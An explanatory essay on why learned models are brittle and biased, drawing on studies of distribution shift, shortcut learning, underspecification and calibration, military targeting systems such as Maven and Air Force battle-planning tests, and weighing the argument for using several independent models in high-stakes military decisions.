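# Brittleness and bias in learned systems, and the case for several independent models in high-stakes decisions

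## Learned models and the argument for using several

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from example data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Spam filters, chatbots and many of the tools armed forces now use to sort intelligence are learned models. Such models can be brittle, meaning their performance can fall sharply when conditions change in ways a competent person would handle. They can also be biased, meaning their errors lean consistently in one direction or fall more heavily on one group or kind of case. Where an error would do serious harm, people often propose consulting several models that differ in design, data or method, so that a mistake by one shows up as a disagreement with the others.

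Many military uses of learned models are decision-support systems, software that sorts information or proposes actions for a person who makes the decision. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) trace such systems back to the 1970s, when engineers built them from elaborate decision trees. Newer ones include learned models that pick out tanks, aircraft or soldiers in sensor feeds. They also argue that a criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another, and that people should name the exact system they mean. For example, an air force might want a model that labels every vehicle in an aerial image as military or civilian, and an officer would use the labels when deciding what to strike.

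### Training and testing

Developers of the vehicle model start with images in which people have already marked each vehicle as one or the other. The model is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, often millions of them. For each image the formula turns the pixel values into a score for "military", and a second formula, the loss, measures how far that score lies from the human label. A training algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss, and it repeats this over the whole collection many times. The average loss over the n training examples is the training error:

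R = (1/n) × [ l(f(x₁), y₁) + … + l(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

Here x is an image, y its label, f(x) the model's output and l the loss. If the loss is 1 when the output is wrong and 0 when it is right, R is the share of training images that the model gets wrong.

A low training error is little evidence that a model will do well on new data. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, compares a model that memorises its training data to a student who memorises old exam papers, answers repeated questions perfectly and may freeze at a new one. A flexible enough model can fit any set of labels, even random ones. Developers therefore keep some of the labelled images out of training and compute the error rate on them afterwards. Because the model is fixed by then, this is the ordinary statistical problem of estimating an average from a sample. If the vehicle model mislabels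 50 of 1,000 held-out images, its estimated error rate is 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3.6 to 6.4 per cent.

The estimate is reliable only if the held-out images are new. Developers who try dozens of versions and keep whichever does best on the test images get a score that is too high. Near-duplicates shared between the training and test images also inflate the score. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) cut small windows at random from large aerial photographs, so the same parked car could appear in several windows. They therefore reserved a separate area for testing.

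### Good scores under other conditions

Even a clean test estimates the error rate only for images from the same source as the training images. Formally, the assumption is that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Dive into Deep Learning notes that once this shift occurs, we can't infer anything about the new error rate without some further assumption about how the two sources relate.

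Fang and colleagues measured how much such a shift can reduce detection performance. They assembled aerial images from Selwyn in New Zealand and from Utah, all at a resolution of 12.5 centimetres per pixel, and trained four vehicle detectors of different designs. They scored the detectors by average precision, a figure out of 100 that rises as a detector finds more of the vehicles and makes fewer false detections. Detectors trained on New Zealand images scored between 53.1 and 63.2 on Utah images. Each design scored at least 25.7 points higher when trained on Utah images instead. The Utah images show more off-road vehicles on sand and rock, while the New Zealand images show mostly urban vehicles on orderly roads. A person who can spot a car in one set would have little trouble in the other, so this is a fair example of brittleness.

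Military vehicles are further removed from ordinary training data. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on new recordings from France and Norway, which included battle tanks, armoured carriers, howitzers and civilian cars. Nearly all the detectors had been trained on the same collection of everyday photographs. The best reached an average precision of 29.3. Some of the shortfall comes from the scoring, because the human annotators drew their boxes around the whole tank, including the gun barrel, and the detectors sometimes left the barrel out. The study also included no detector trained on military images, so it shows that the score was low but not how far performance dropped. Both studies test only whether a detector finds vehicles.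 Liezenga and colleagues merged tanks and cars into a single class, so they did not test whether the detectors could tell military vehicles from civilian ones, which is the harder part of the air force's task.

Test scores are more useful for choosing between models than for predicting their accuracy on other data. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems observes that the ranking of image models on one dataset tends to hold on others, while their accuracy figures do not, even when the datasets are similar. A test could therefore show the air force which of its candidate models is probably best, but not whether that model is good enough. Rankings can also change with the training data. When Fang and colleagues tested detectors on images from Utah, two versions of the widely used YOLO design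 scored almost the same after training on New Zealand images, but the newer version led by nearly 14 points after both had trained on a different public collection.

### High stakes

Here, a decision is high-stakes when errors are harmful and hard to reverse, the important events are rare, an adversary is involved, and there is little time to decide.

If a model labels a civilian lorry "military", the lorry may become a target, and if it labels a tank "civilian", the tank may go on to fire on troops. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, recall that in 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries, operating largely automatically, shot down a British and a US Navy aircraft over Iraq and killed three aircrew. Such errors cannot be undone. The two kinds of mislabelling also harm different people, so a commander needs to know how often each occurs, which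 a single error rate does not show.

This problem is worse when the target is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 vehicles in view are military, and the model mislabels 1 per cent of each kind. It will label about 10 military vehicles and 100 civilian ones as military, so about ten in eleven of its "military" labels will be wrong, although the model is right 99 per cent of the time. Rare events are also hard to test. If a model makes no errors on 300 images of an unusual vehicle, its true error rate on that vehicle could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that combat data is scarce and that enemy deception can skew what there is. An opponent who paints, covers or disguises vehicles chooses which images the model receives, and has every reason to choose ones it will mislabel.

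Software has shortened the time available for targeting decisions. Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting platform, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* That is about one every 86 seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes an earlier army demonstration in which 20 people with Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. American doctrine still requires positive identification of the target, an estimate of harm to civilians and a legal review before a strike, but Kane and Chaudhry doubt that reviewers can carry out these checks seriously at such a pace. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems* also notes a gap in the formal rules, since the Pentagon's principal directive on autonomy in weapons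 does not cover software that only recommends targets.

The current accuracy of Maven's labels is not public. The latest figures Kane and Chaudhry could find are from 2024, when Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time and human analysts did so 84 per cent of the time. A newsletter summary, *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, adds that Maven's training data over-represented deserts and that its success rate dropped elsewhere. These figures describe a system two years older than the one in use over Iran, so they are weak evidence of its present accuracy.

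### A spare and a second opinion

People who call for several models may want continuity or independent judgement. Continuity means that another model can take over if a supplier withdraws its model or the model breaks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, had this aim in mind. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) quotes him asking "what if this software went down", and *Pentagon will 'never again' rely on a single AI provider, official says* (Defense One, 2026) reports his promise that the department would not again be "single-threaded" on one model. Independent judgement means a second opinion on the same case from a model that makes its mistakes on different cases. William Keenan, a blogger for the Times of Israel, has this aim when he urges intelligence agencies to run several models against each other to expose fragile inferences.

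The two aims, continuity and a second opinion, require different kinds of model. For continuity, the air force would like a spare vehicle model that behaves as much like the first as possible, so that officers can switch without retraining. A copy run by another supplier on other computers would be close to ideal. But that copy would be worthless as a second opinion, because it would mislabel the same vehicles as the original. A slow model that uses only heat images might be a good check on the main model but a hopeless replacement for it.

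A buyer who wants continuity tests for it by switching off the first model and timing how long the work takes to resume. A buyer who wants independent judgement runs both models on the same images and counts how often both are wrong on the same image. Success for the second buyer depends on "whether those models fail independently" (*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, 2026), not on the number of suppliers.

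### The argument in four premises

The case for several models as a source of independent judgement runs as follows.

1. A single learned model will sometimes fail badly, in cases that its makers cannot list beforehand.
2. Models built differently will often not fail on the same cases.
3. A workable rule can turn the differences between models into fewer wrong decisions.
4. The gain exceeds the cost and the added risks, compared with spending the same effort on one model.

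Therefore, high-stakes decisions should draw on several models.

The argument depends largely on the second half of premise 1, that no list of a model's failures is complete. If developers could list them all, they could collect images of just those cases, or forbid the model's use in them, and one model would be enough. Some failures are easy to foresee, and anyone who planned to fly a New Zealand model over Utah could have expected trouble. But *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the work of more than a hundred experts, for the finding that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance. This supports the claim that failures surprise testers, though it doesn't establish how severe those failures are.

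Premise 2 requires only that one model is often right where another is wrong. This is weaker than full independence, which would mean that knowing one model is wrong on a case does not change the chance that another is wrong on it. Average scores cannot establish even the weaker condition. All four detectors of Fang and colleagues did badly on Utah, but the averages do not show whether they missed the same vehicles. If they did, three of the four add nothing. Differences in design also do not protect against a fault in the input. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) describes three different models that all read one corrupted data stream. Their vote looks like three opinions, but a single fault can defeat it. The same is true of three vehicle models that work from one falsified photograph.

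If two models disagree about whether a lorry is military, the disagreement can prevent harm only if there is a procedure for acting on it, as premise 3 requires. If the air force treats a vehicle as military only when both models label it so, it will fire on fewer civilians but miss more tanks. If one "military" label is enough, the reverse happens. A majority vote among three models can reduce both kinds of error if their errors are independent enough, and referring each dispute to an analyst works only if the analyst has time. Evidence from software engineering is partly encouraging. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites one experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from roughly 387 to 131, and another in which combining models improved reliability by less than half of what independence would predict.

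The first three premises could all be true and the conclusion still false, because the money and staff for a second and third model could go into the first instead. Extra models also bring risks. Each supplier is one more organisation that an enemy can infiltrate, and an officer who sees three matching labels may check less carefully than one who sees a single label. A single model can also improve a good deal. Fang and colleagues generated artificial Utah images with the help of real ones marked only for whether a vehicle was present. Detectors given the artificial images scored between 5.6 and 16.3 points higher than with training on New Zealand images alone. Liezenga and colleagues likewise recommend investing in varied military image collections. Neither team ran the comparison that premise 4 calls for, between a group of ordinary detectors and one detector that had received the whole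 group's budget in better data and testing.

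## Why models fail on unfamiliar inputs

A model is brittle only if its performance falls sharply where a competent person's would not. To detect this, testers need the model's error rate before and after conditions change, and some idea of how people cope with the same change. For example, a vehicle model is brittle if it mislabels 2 per cent of vehicles in summer images and 40 per cent in images with snow, while human analysts go from 2 per cent to 4. A model that mislabels 10 per cent in both seasons is inaccurate but not brittle, and it may be easier to use because officers know how many wrong labels to expect. A model that fails in thick fog isn't brittle in this sense if the analysts fail too.

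Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, uses "brittle" more broadly. The Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes her 2020 definition, under which an algorithm is brittle when it "cannot generalize or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions". Her definition would include the failure in fog. The narrower definition is more useful for deciding whether to trust a model or a person with a task.

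Random noise is a separate problem. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a history of Project Maven, describes an example. The first Maven algorithms, which the US military tried in Somalia, examined each frame of drone video separately, so they would find an object in one frame and lose it in the next. The boxes on the screen flickered, and the analysts soon stopped using the software. Averaging over many frames removes much of this noise but does little to fix errors caused by snow, because the snow is in every frame.

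### Three ways conditions can change

Write x for an image and y for its label, as before. The probability of meeting a given image with a given label splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts distribution shifts by which of four probabilities changes. P(x) is how common each kind of image is, and P(y | x) is how likely a label is to be correct for a given image. P(y) is how common each class is, and P(x | y) describes what members of that class look like.

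In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while P(y | x) stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a model that learns to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and is then tested on cartoons. The move from New Zealand to Utah is largely a covariate shift, since a pickup is labeled civilian whether it is on sand or tarmac, but the New Zealand images contain few pickups on sand. Training on images from the new place usually helps.

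In label shift, the frequency of each class, P(y), changes, but each class looks the same as before. Suppose developers train the vehicle model on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, and it labels 95 per cent of each correctly. In a test with the same mix, 95 per cent of its "military" labels are right. The air force then flies it over a city where one vehicle in 100 is military. As in the earlier example of rare targets, only 16 per cent of its "military" labels are now right. If the air force knows the new frequency, it can correct exactly for the shift by multiplying the old odds that a "military" label is right by the ratio of the new class odds to the old ones. The old odds were 19 to 1 and the ratio is 1/99, which gives about 0.19 to 1, or 16 per cent. In war, the air force often has to guess the new frequency, because the opponent decides how many tanks to send.

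In a concept shift, P(y | x) itself changes. If a militia started carrying rockets in a common type of white van, the same picture of a van would need a different label. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes this as the hardest kind of shift for any method that learns from examples, because the change happens outside the learning procedure and no method can withstand arbitrary changes of this kind. Neither more of the old data nor a second model trained on the same old labels would help the air force.

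Labels can go out of date in the same way. On the first day of the war in Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which found that the building had stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. A label made before the wall could have marked the building as military and later gone out of date, though this does not explain how the strike came about.

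One kind of shift can also turn into another. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) shows that a pure shift of inputs may no longer be pure after processing discards information. For example, a sharp photograph might be enough to tell a bus from a missile launcher anywhere. If software shrinks the photograph to a few pixels, both become a long dark rectangle, which is usually a bus in a city and may well be a launcher near a desert base. The correct label for the same few pixels now depends on the place, so developers who compress images to save bandwidth can make the problem harder.

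### Shortcuts

A model copes much worse than a person when conditions change, largely because it may have learned a different rule from the one its developers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gave this problem its usual name, shortcut learning. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions.

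In one simple demonstration, researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and position. At least three rules fitted the training images: judge by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or judge by position. The researchers intended the network to judge by shape, but the training images did not favour that rule over the others.

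Geirhos and colleagues collected similar cases from practical work. Some image models recognised cows on grass but failed on cows at the beach. One model detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases. The vehicle model could go wrong in the same way. If most of its training tanks stood on bare earth and most of its civilian cars on tarmac, bare earth would be a good predictor of "military", and the model might label off-road pickups in Utah as tanks.

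The network in the star and moon experiment could use position because it connected every pixel to every unit in its next layer. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken that shortcut. A difference in design can therefore rule out a particular shortcut, which is directly relevant to the case for several models. But a convolutional design would not have stopped the second network from counting white pixels.

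They also argued that larger datasets do not remove shortcuts, because large collections have regularities of their own. Later work supports this for tests of vision-language models, which take in images and text. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined tests in which a model must recognise that a question has no answer. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal signals of one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while giving it only the text of each question. They measured how often the classifiers ranked an unanswerable question above an answerable one, so chance is 50 per cent. The scores on two established sets were 100 and 99.8 per cent, because the makers of those sets had produced unanswerable questions by deleting options or using stock phrases, which made them recognisable from the wording. The score on the researchers' own, more carefully built set was 48 per cent.

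These results show that a shortcut was available, but not whether any particular model used it. Even so, a high score on such a test is poor evidence that a model examined the picture. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) raises the same concern about five collections of safety tests, where a model can infer the correct label from the wording alone or from pixel statistics alone.

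### Equal scores, different models

Models trained on the same data often take different shortcuts, so testers can't study one model and know the weaknesses of the rest. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but differ in other ways, much as a system with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions.

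They trained 50 image classifiers of a standard design, ResNet-50, with the same data and procedure, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training images. They also trained 30 versions of a larger model, BiT, varying only the last stage of training. Then they gave all the models stress tests, including heavily corrupted images and ObjectNet, a collection of images of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between models in brackets.

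| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The 50 ResNet models performed almost identically on standard images, but most scored between 15 and 25 per cent on pixelated ones. Their standard scores did not reliably predict which would do better on pixelated images, so a buyer using those scores to pick a model for such images would have been choosing more or less at random.

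The models also disagreed more on unfamiliar images. A typical pair of ResNet models gave different answers on about 25 per cent of comparable standard images and on 51 per cent of ObjectNet images. This gives some support to using disagreement as a warning. But each model was right on only 26 per cent of the ObjectNet images, and the pair agreed on 49 per cent, so both models gave the same wrong answer on at least 23 per cent.

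D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from faults that the training data impose on every good model. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they already suspected. Any model that gets the best possible test score on such pictures has to use the ink, whatever seed it is trained from. Underspecification affects traits such as how well a model handles pixelation, which may change with the seed. Anyone using several models to check each other should worry more about faults like the reliance on ink, since models trained on the same pictures will share them.

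More recent work has extended and qualified this finding. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) applies it to financial forecasting, where the data predict the future so weakly that many parameter settings have nearly the same loss. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) works out the smallest stress test that would distinguish between two models with equal scores. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that equally valid medical models give conflicting predictions for individual patients, but that these conflicts are less common among larger models when they are also more accurate. Better models can therefore reduce underspecification.

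### Why confidence stays high

A model that fails on unfamiliar images would be much less dangerous if its confidence fell too. Officers could set aside every label below, say, 80 per cent and check those themselves. To see why this often fails, it helps to know where the confidence figure comes from. The vehicle model computes a score a for "military" and a score b for "civilian", and a standard formula turns the scores into a probability:

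p(military) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If one label's score exceeds the other's by 2.2, the model gives the first label a probability of 90 per cent. The two probabilities always add up to 100 per cent, which leaves no room for "neither" or "this image is unlike anything in training". Even a picture of a haystack gets a label, and a confident one if some feature of the haystack pushes the two scores far apart. Shortcuts make this worse. If the model relies on bare earth as a sign of "military", a pickup in the desert will get a high score for that label. Geirhos and colleagues write that a model trained only to separate classes "has no notion of how realistic examples typically look".

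A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that predictions made with 90 per cent confidence are right about 90 per cent of the time. Developers can check this on held-out images and rescale the confidence scores if needed, but the check covers only images of that sort. D'Amour and colleagues compared two classifiers for diabetic eye disease that differed only in their random seed. The classifiers' calibration was almost identical on the four camera types in the training data but differed markedly on a fifth type that was not in that data.

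Developers can use labelled images from the new conditions to rescale the model's confidence again, but this doesn't always help. Suppose that in snow the model gives tanks 99 per cent for "military" and civilian cars 90 per cent. The figure for cars is far too high, but a threshold of 95 per cent still separates the two. If the scores for tanks and cars are scattered over the same range, no threshold will separate them. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* makes this point about safety filters, where a new threshold cannot fix a score that no longer ranks dangerous inputs above harmless ones. Averaging the outputs of several models often gives better confidence estimates, though their quality depends on how differently the models behave.

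The best-known military example comes from a US Air Force test that Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental target-recognition program did well when its sensor was searching for one surface-to-surface missile and viewed the scene at a slant. When the program was given data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence was 90 per cent.

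Simpson's account is a general's spoken summary, not a published experiment, and the article doesn't give the number of images or the first sensor's exact accuracy. Sensor, angle and number of missiles all changed together, so the test can't show which change caused the failure. Simpson blamed the training data, and Cummings likewise traces brittleness to training data with too much of one type of image or viewpoint. Defense One points out that armed forces are prone to this problem because they may have many images of one type, such as overhead views, and very few of any other. Nobody can easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every side, whereas a car company can get more images of pedestrians by sending out more cars.

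### Maven and the battle-plan tests

Bloomberg published the 2024 figures for Maven (about 60 per cent correct, against 84 for human analysts), but later accounts differ on what they measure. The newsletter item *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives them for "objects". Other accounts give both figures for tanks, and add that Maven's fell to around 30 per cent in snow. The tank version is probably closer to the original, since a summary is more likely to change "tanks" to "objects" than the reverse. If so, the figures are weak evidence of accuracy on lorries or buildings. The fall in snow looks like brittleness, but these accounts give no figure for the analysts in snow, so part of the fall may be because tanks are harder for anyone to identify in those conditions.

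Newer figures are hard to find. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) notes that Maven's budget is classified and that the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. During one raid there, however, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. A model can therefore be useful as a second opinion even if its error rate is worse than people's, because it can catch something they miss.

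The Air Force has tested AI-written battle plans in a series called DASH, which held its second round in the summer of 2025. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes seven teams, six of them from industry, that built tools to match aircraft and weapons to targets. The tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the human staff produced three in 16 minutes. Some of the machine plans would not have worked. One type of error was proposing an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) notes that such subtle errors are harder for people to catch than absurd ones. Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the project, blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in every check.

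The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* is more favourable. It reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. Both accounts can be true. The cloud error may not be brittleness, since a tool that does not account for cloud will make the same mistake on every cloudy day, and its developers can fix it once they know.

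In the third round, in September 2025, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, against 48 per cent for the human teams, who took about 19 minutes per plan. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) explains that the organisers had deliberately put the people in an unfamiliar situation, outside their training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool, meanwhile, had put all the briefing data into a uniform format, corrected the spreadsheets and translated the narratives beforehand. Learned models do best on tidy inputs like these. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational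 use.

The third round also did not fully simulate weather. Organisers announced its effects themselves, for example by declaring an airfield closed, so the rise to 97 per cent does not show that the tools had stopped making errors like the one about clouds. Two further tests followed in 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions, and *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a joint crew of Air Force and Space Force operators and data on their workload. These findings cover how quickly and comfortably people work with the tools, but not how many of the plans would succeed.

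Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, favours narrow uses in which operators still have a good sense of what the answer should look like. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that people can then check the software's work (*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*). This safeguard is sensible where it is available, but it gives up some of the tools' benefit, since they are most attractive where people cannot do the work themselves.

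### Have stronger models outgrown the problem?

Much of this evidence is old. The central papers on shortcuts and underspecification date from 2020, the Air Force test from 2021 and the Maven figures from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. Size and better training help. In the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, the larger model scored twice as high on ObjectNet as the smaller one. It would be reasonable to expect the strongest models of 2026 to avoid simple failures.

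In November 2026, Google researchers tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four. Within a family, the researchers changed names, clause order or picture layout but kept the task and its difficulty the same. They asked each of 18 models every question six times.

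The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then asked how often a model would get a whole family right, with four tries at each of its four questions. On this measure the five averaged 86 per cent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92 per cent.

Some fall is inevitable when all 16 answers in a family must be right. If every answer had the same independent 97 per cent chance of being correct, only about 60 per cent of families would be perfect. The real figure is much higher because the errors are concentrated on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right. Asking the same model again would often expose the inconsistent errors, which are noise, but would not help with the consistent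 ones.

The consistent failures look like brittleness on a small scale. Among the 12 best models, most question families with any failure had only one question that caused trouble, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. Success on one question was therefore weak evidence that a model would succeed on a very similar one. Human difficulty did not predict model difficulty either. The visual questions were the easiest for people but the hardest for the models, and questions that all four human raters had solved were no easier for the models than questions that three had solved.

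Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The most common faults were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects, and partly hidden objects repeatedly caused trouble. Longer reasoning helped much less with vision than with other tasks. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its score rose by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision. The wording of the answers also gave little warning of failure. Expressions of doubt appeared in 39 per cent of the examined failures by Anthropic's models, 14 per cent of those by Google's and 7 per cent of those by OpenAI's. The researchers did not count expressions of doubt in correct answers, so these figures don't show that doubt signals an error.

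The test has limits that weaken it as an answer to the objection. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed, so 14 per cent is not the failure rate on everyday questions. The test also does not show that people are more reliable. Individual raters were right 91 per cent of the time on the original questions of the final set, which is below the best models' score, and nobody tested them on repeats and variants. Models are also improving quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 got 50 per cent of families entirely right, and its successor, released in November, got 74 per cent. These are general-purpose models, while the detectors that Liezenga and colleagues tested in 2026 were specialised and scored far lower. An air force that runs a small detector on a drone does not automatically benefit from the largest models' gains.

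The failures in this study were fairly predictable in kind but much less predictable case by case. A buyer who read it would know to test a vehicle model on counting, positions and half-hidden objects. But neither a model's success on a similar image nor a person's sense of what is easy would indicate which image the model will get wrong. Different models also failed together more often than chance would suggest. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers. A user with three of those models might well have seen all three give a wrong answer to a question that people find simple.

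## Where systematic bias comes from

Unlike a brittle model, which fails after conditions change, a biased model can fail on inputs just like its training data, and its errors are consistently in the same direction. Whether a second model helps depends on where the bias comes from, because models that learned from the same source will often share the same bias.

### Two meanings of bias

In statistics, bias is the gap between a method's average estimate and the truth. Suppose the air force has a second model that counts the people in a building before a strike. Developers train it many times, each time on a fresh sample of images. For a building with ten people inside, the trained versions give counts of 7, 9, 8 and so on, with an average of 8.

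bias = average estimate − true value = 8 − 10 = −2

The scatter around 8 is variance, and averaging many versions removes it. The shortfall of two people remains however many versions the developers average.

The social meaning of bias concerns who bears the errors. In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2024) found that experts don't agree on what bias means. Some use the word neutrally for any skew, such as a self-driving car performing best in London because its training data came from there. Others reserve it for systems that unfairly treat certain groups of people worse. Blanchard and Bruun recommend a definition of the second kind for talks between governments, because the states that raise the subject mostly worry about unfairness.

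A model can have a statistical bias without a social one, and vice versa. If the counting model reports two people too few in every building, whoever lives there, it has a statistical bias but no social one. Another model might be right on average everywhere but typically off by one person in a wealthy district and by six in a refugee settlement. It has no statistical bias in either place, yet the dangerous undercounts fall mostly on refugees. A third model might count three too many in one district and three too few in the other. Its average error over the city could be zero, so the citywide figure would hide both errors. A buyer therefore needs the average error and the spread of errors for each group.

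### How the lean gets in

The most familiar source of systematic bias is the choice of training examples. Blanchard and Bruun describe a system for identifying protected buildings that was trained mainly on Western ones, so it recognizes European churches but not places of worship elsewhere. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, describe a system that looks for civilians near a target but misses people in wheelchairs because its training images included few of them. Adding images of the underrepresented kind usually reduces this bias.

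Labels reflect the judgement of the people who wrote them. If annotators assume that a pickup with armed men in the back belongs to a militia, the vehicle model will learn that rule. In some places the men may be hunters or wedding guests, and Bruun and Bo warn that a rifle can be a sign of either. Testing on held-out images will not reveal the mistake if the same annotators labelled those too, because the test will count the model's repetition of the mistake as correct.

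Developers often can't observe what they care about, so they train the model on something they can measure instead. Bruun and Bo give the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers also use them heavily. In a hypothetical town, 160 of 200 fighters use prepaid cards, as do 6,000 of 10,000 migrant workers and 4,500 of the 90,000 other residents. The system would flag 10,660 people, of whom 1.5 per cent are fighters. It would flag 60 per cent of the migrant workers and 5 per cent of the other residents. More accurate phone records would not help, because the system already measures card use correctly.

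The training objective can add bias even if the data and labels are accurate. Training lowers the average loss, so a common group counts for more than a rare one. Suppose the training data contain 9,500 cars and 500 ambulances. One version of the vehicle model mislabels 1 per cent of the cars and 20 per cent of the ambulances, which makes 195 errors. Another mislabels 2 per cent of each, which makes 200. Training on the average error favours the first version, although its error rate on ambulances is ten times higher. Developers can change this by giving errors on ambulances more weight, but somebody first has to decide that ambulances matter and label them as a separate group.

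Blanchard and Bruun add that bias can enter after delivery, through the distribution shift discussed earlier, when people use a system in a setting its designers did not expect.

### Why one threshold treats groups differently

Face recognition offers the best measurements of bias in a security tool, because testers know who is in each photograph. A program turns each face into a list of numbers and computes a similarity score for any two lists. If the score reaches a threshold the operator sets, the program reports a match. A false match pairs photographs of two different people, and a miss is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses.

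Suppose that, in one group, the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve, and the threshold lies four standard deviations above its centre. About one pair in 32,000 will match falsely. In another group, the program gives such pairs slightly higher scores, which moves the curve up by one standard deviation. The same threshold is now only three standard deviations above the centre, and about one pair in 740 will match falsely, 43 times the rate in the first group.

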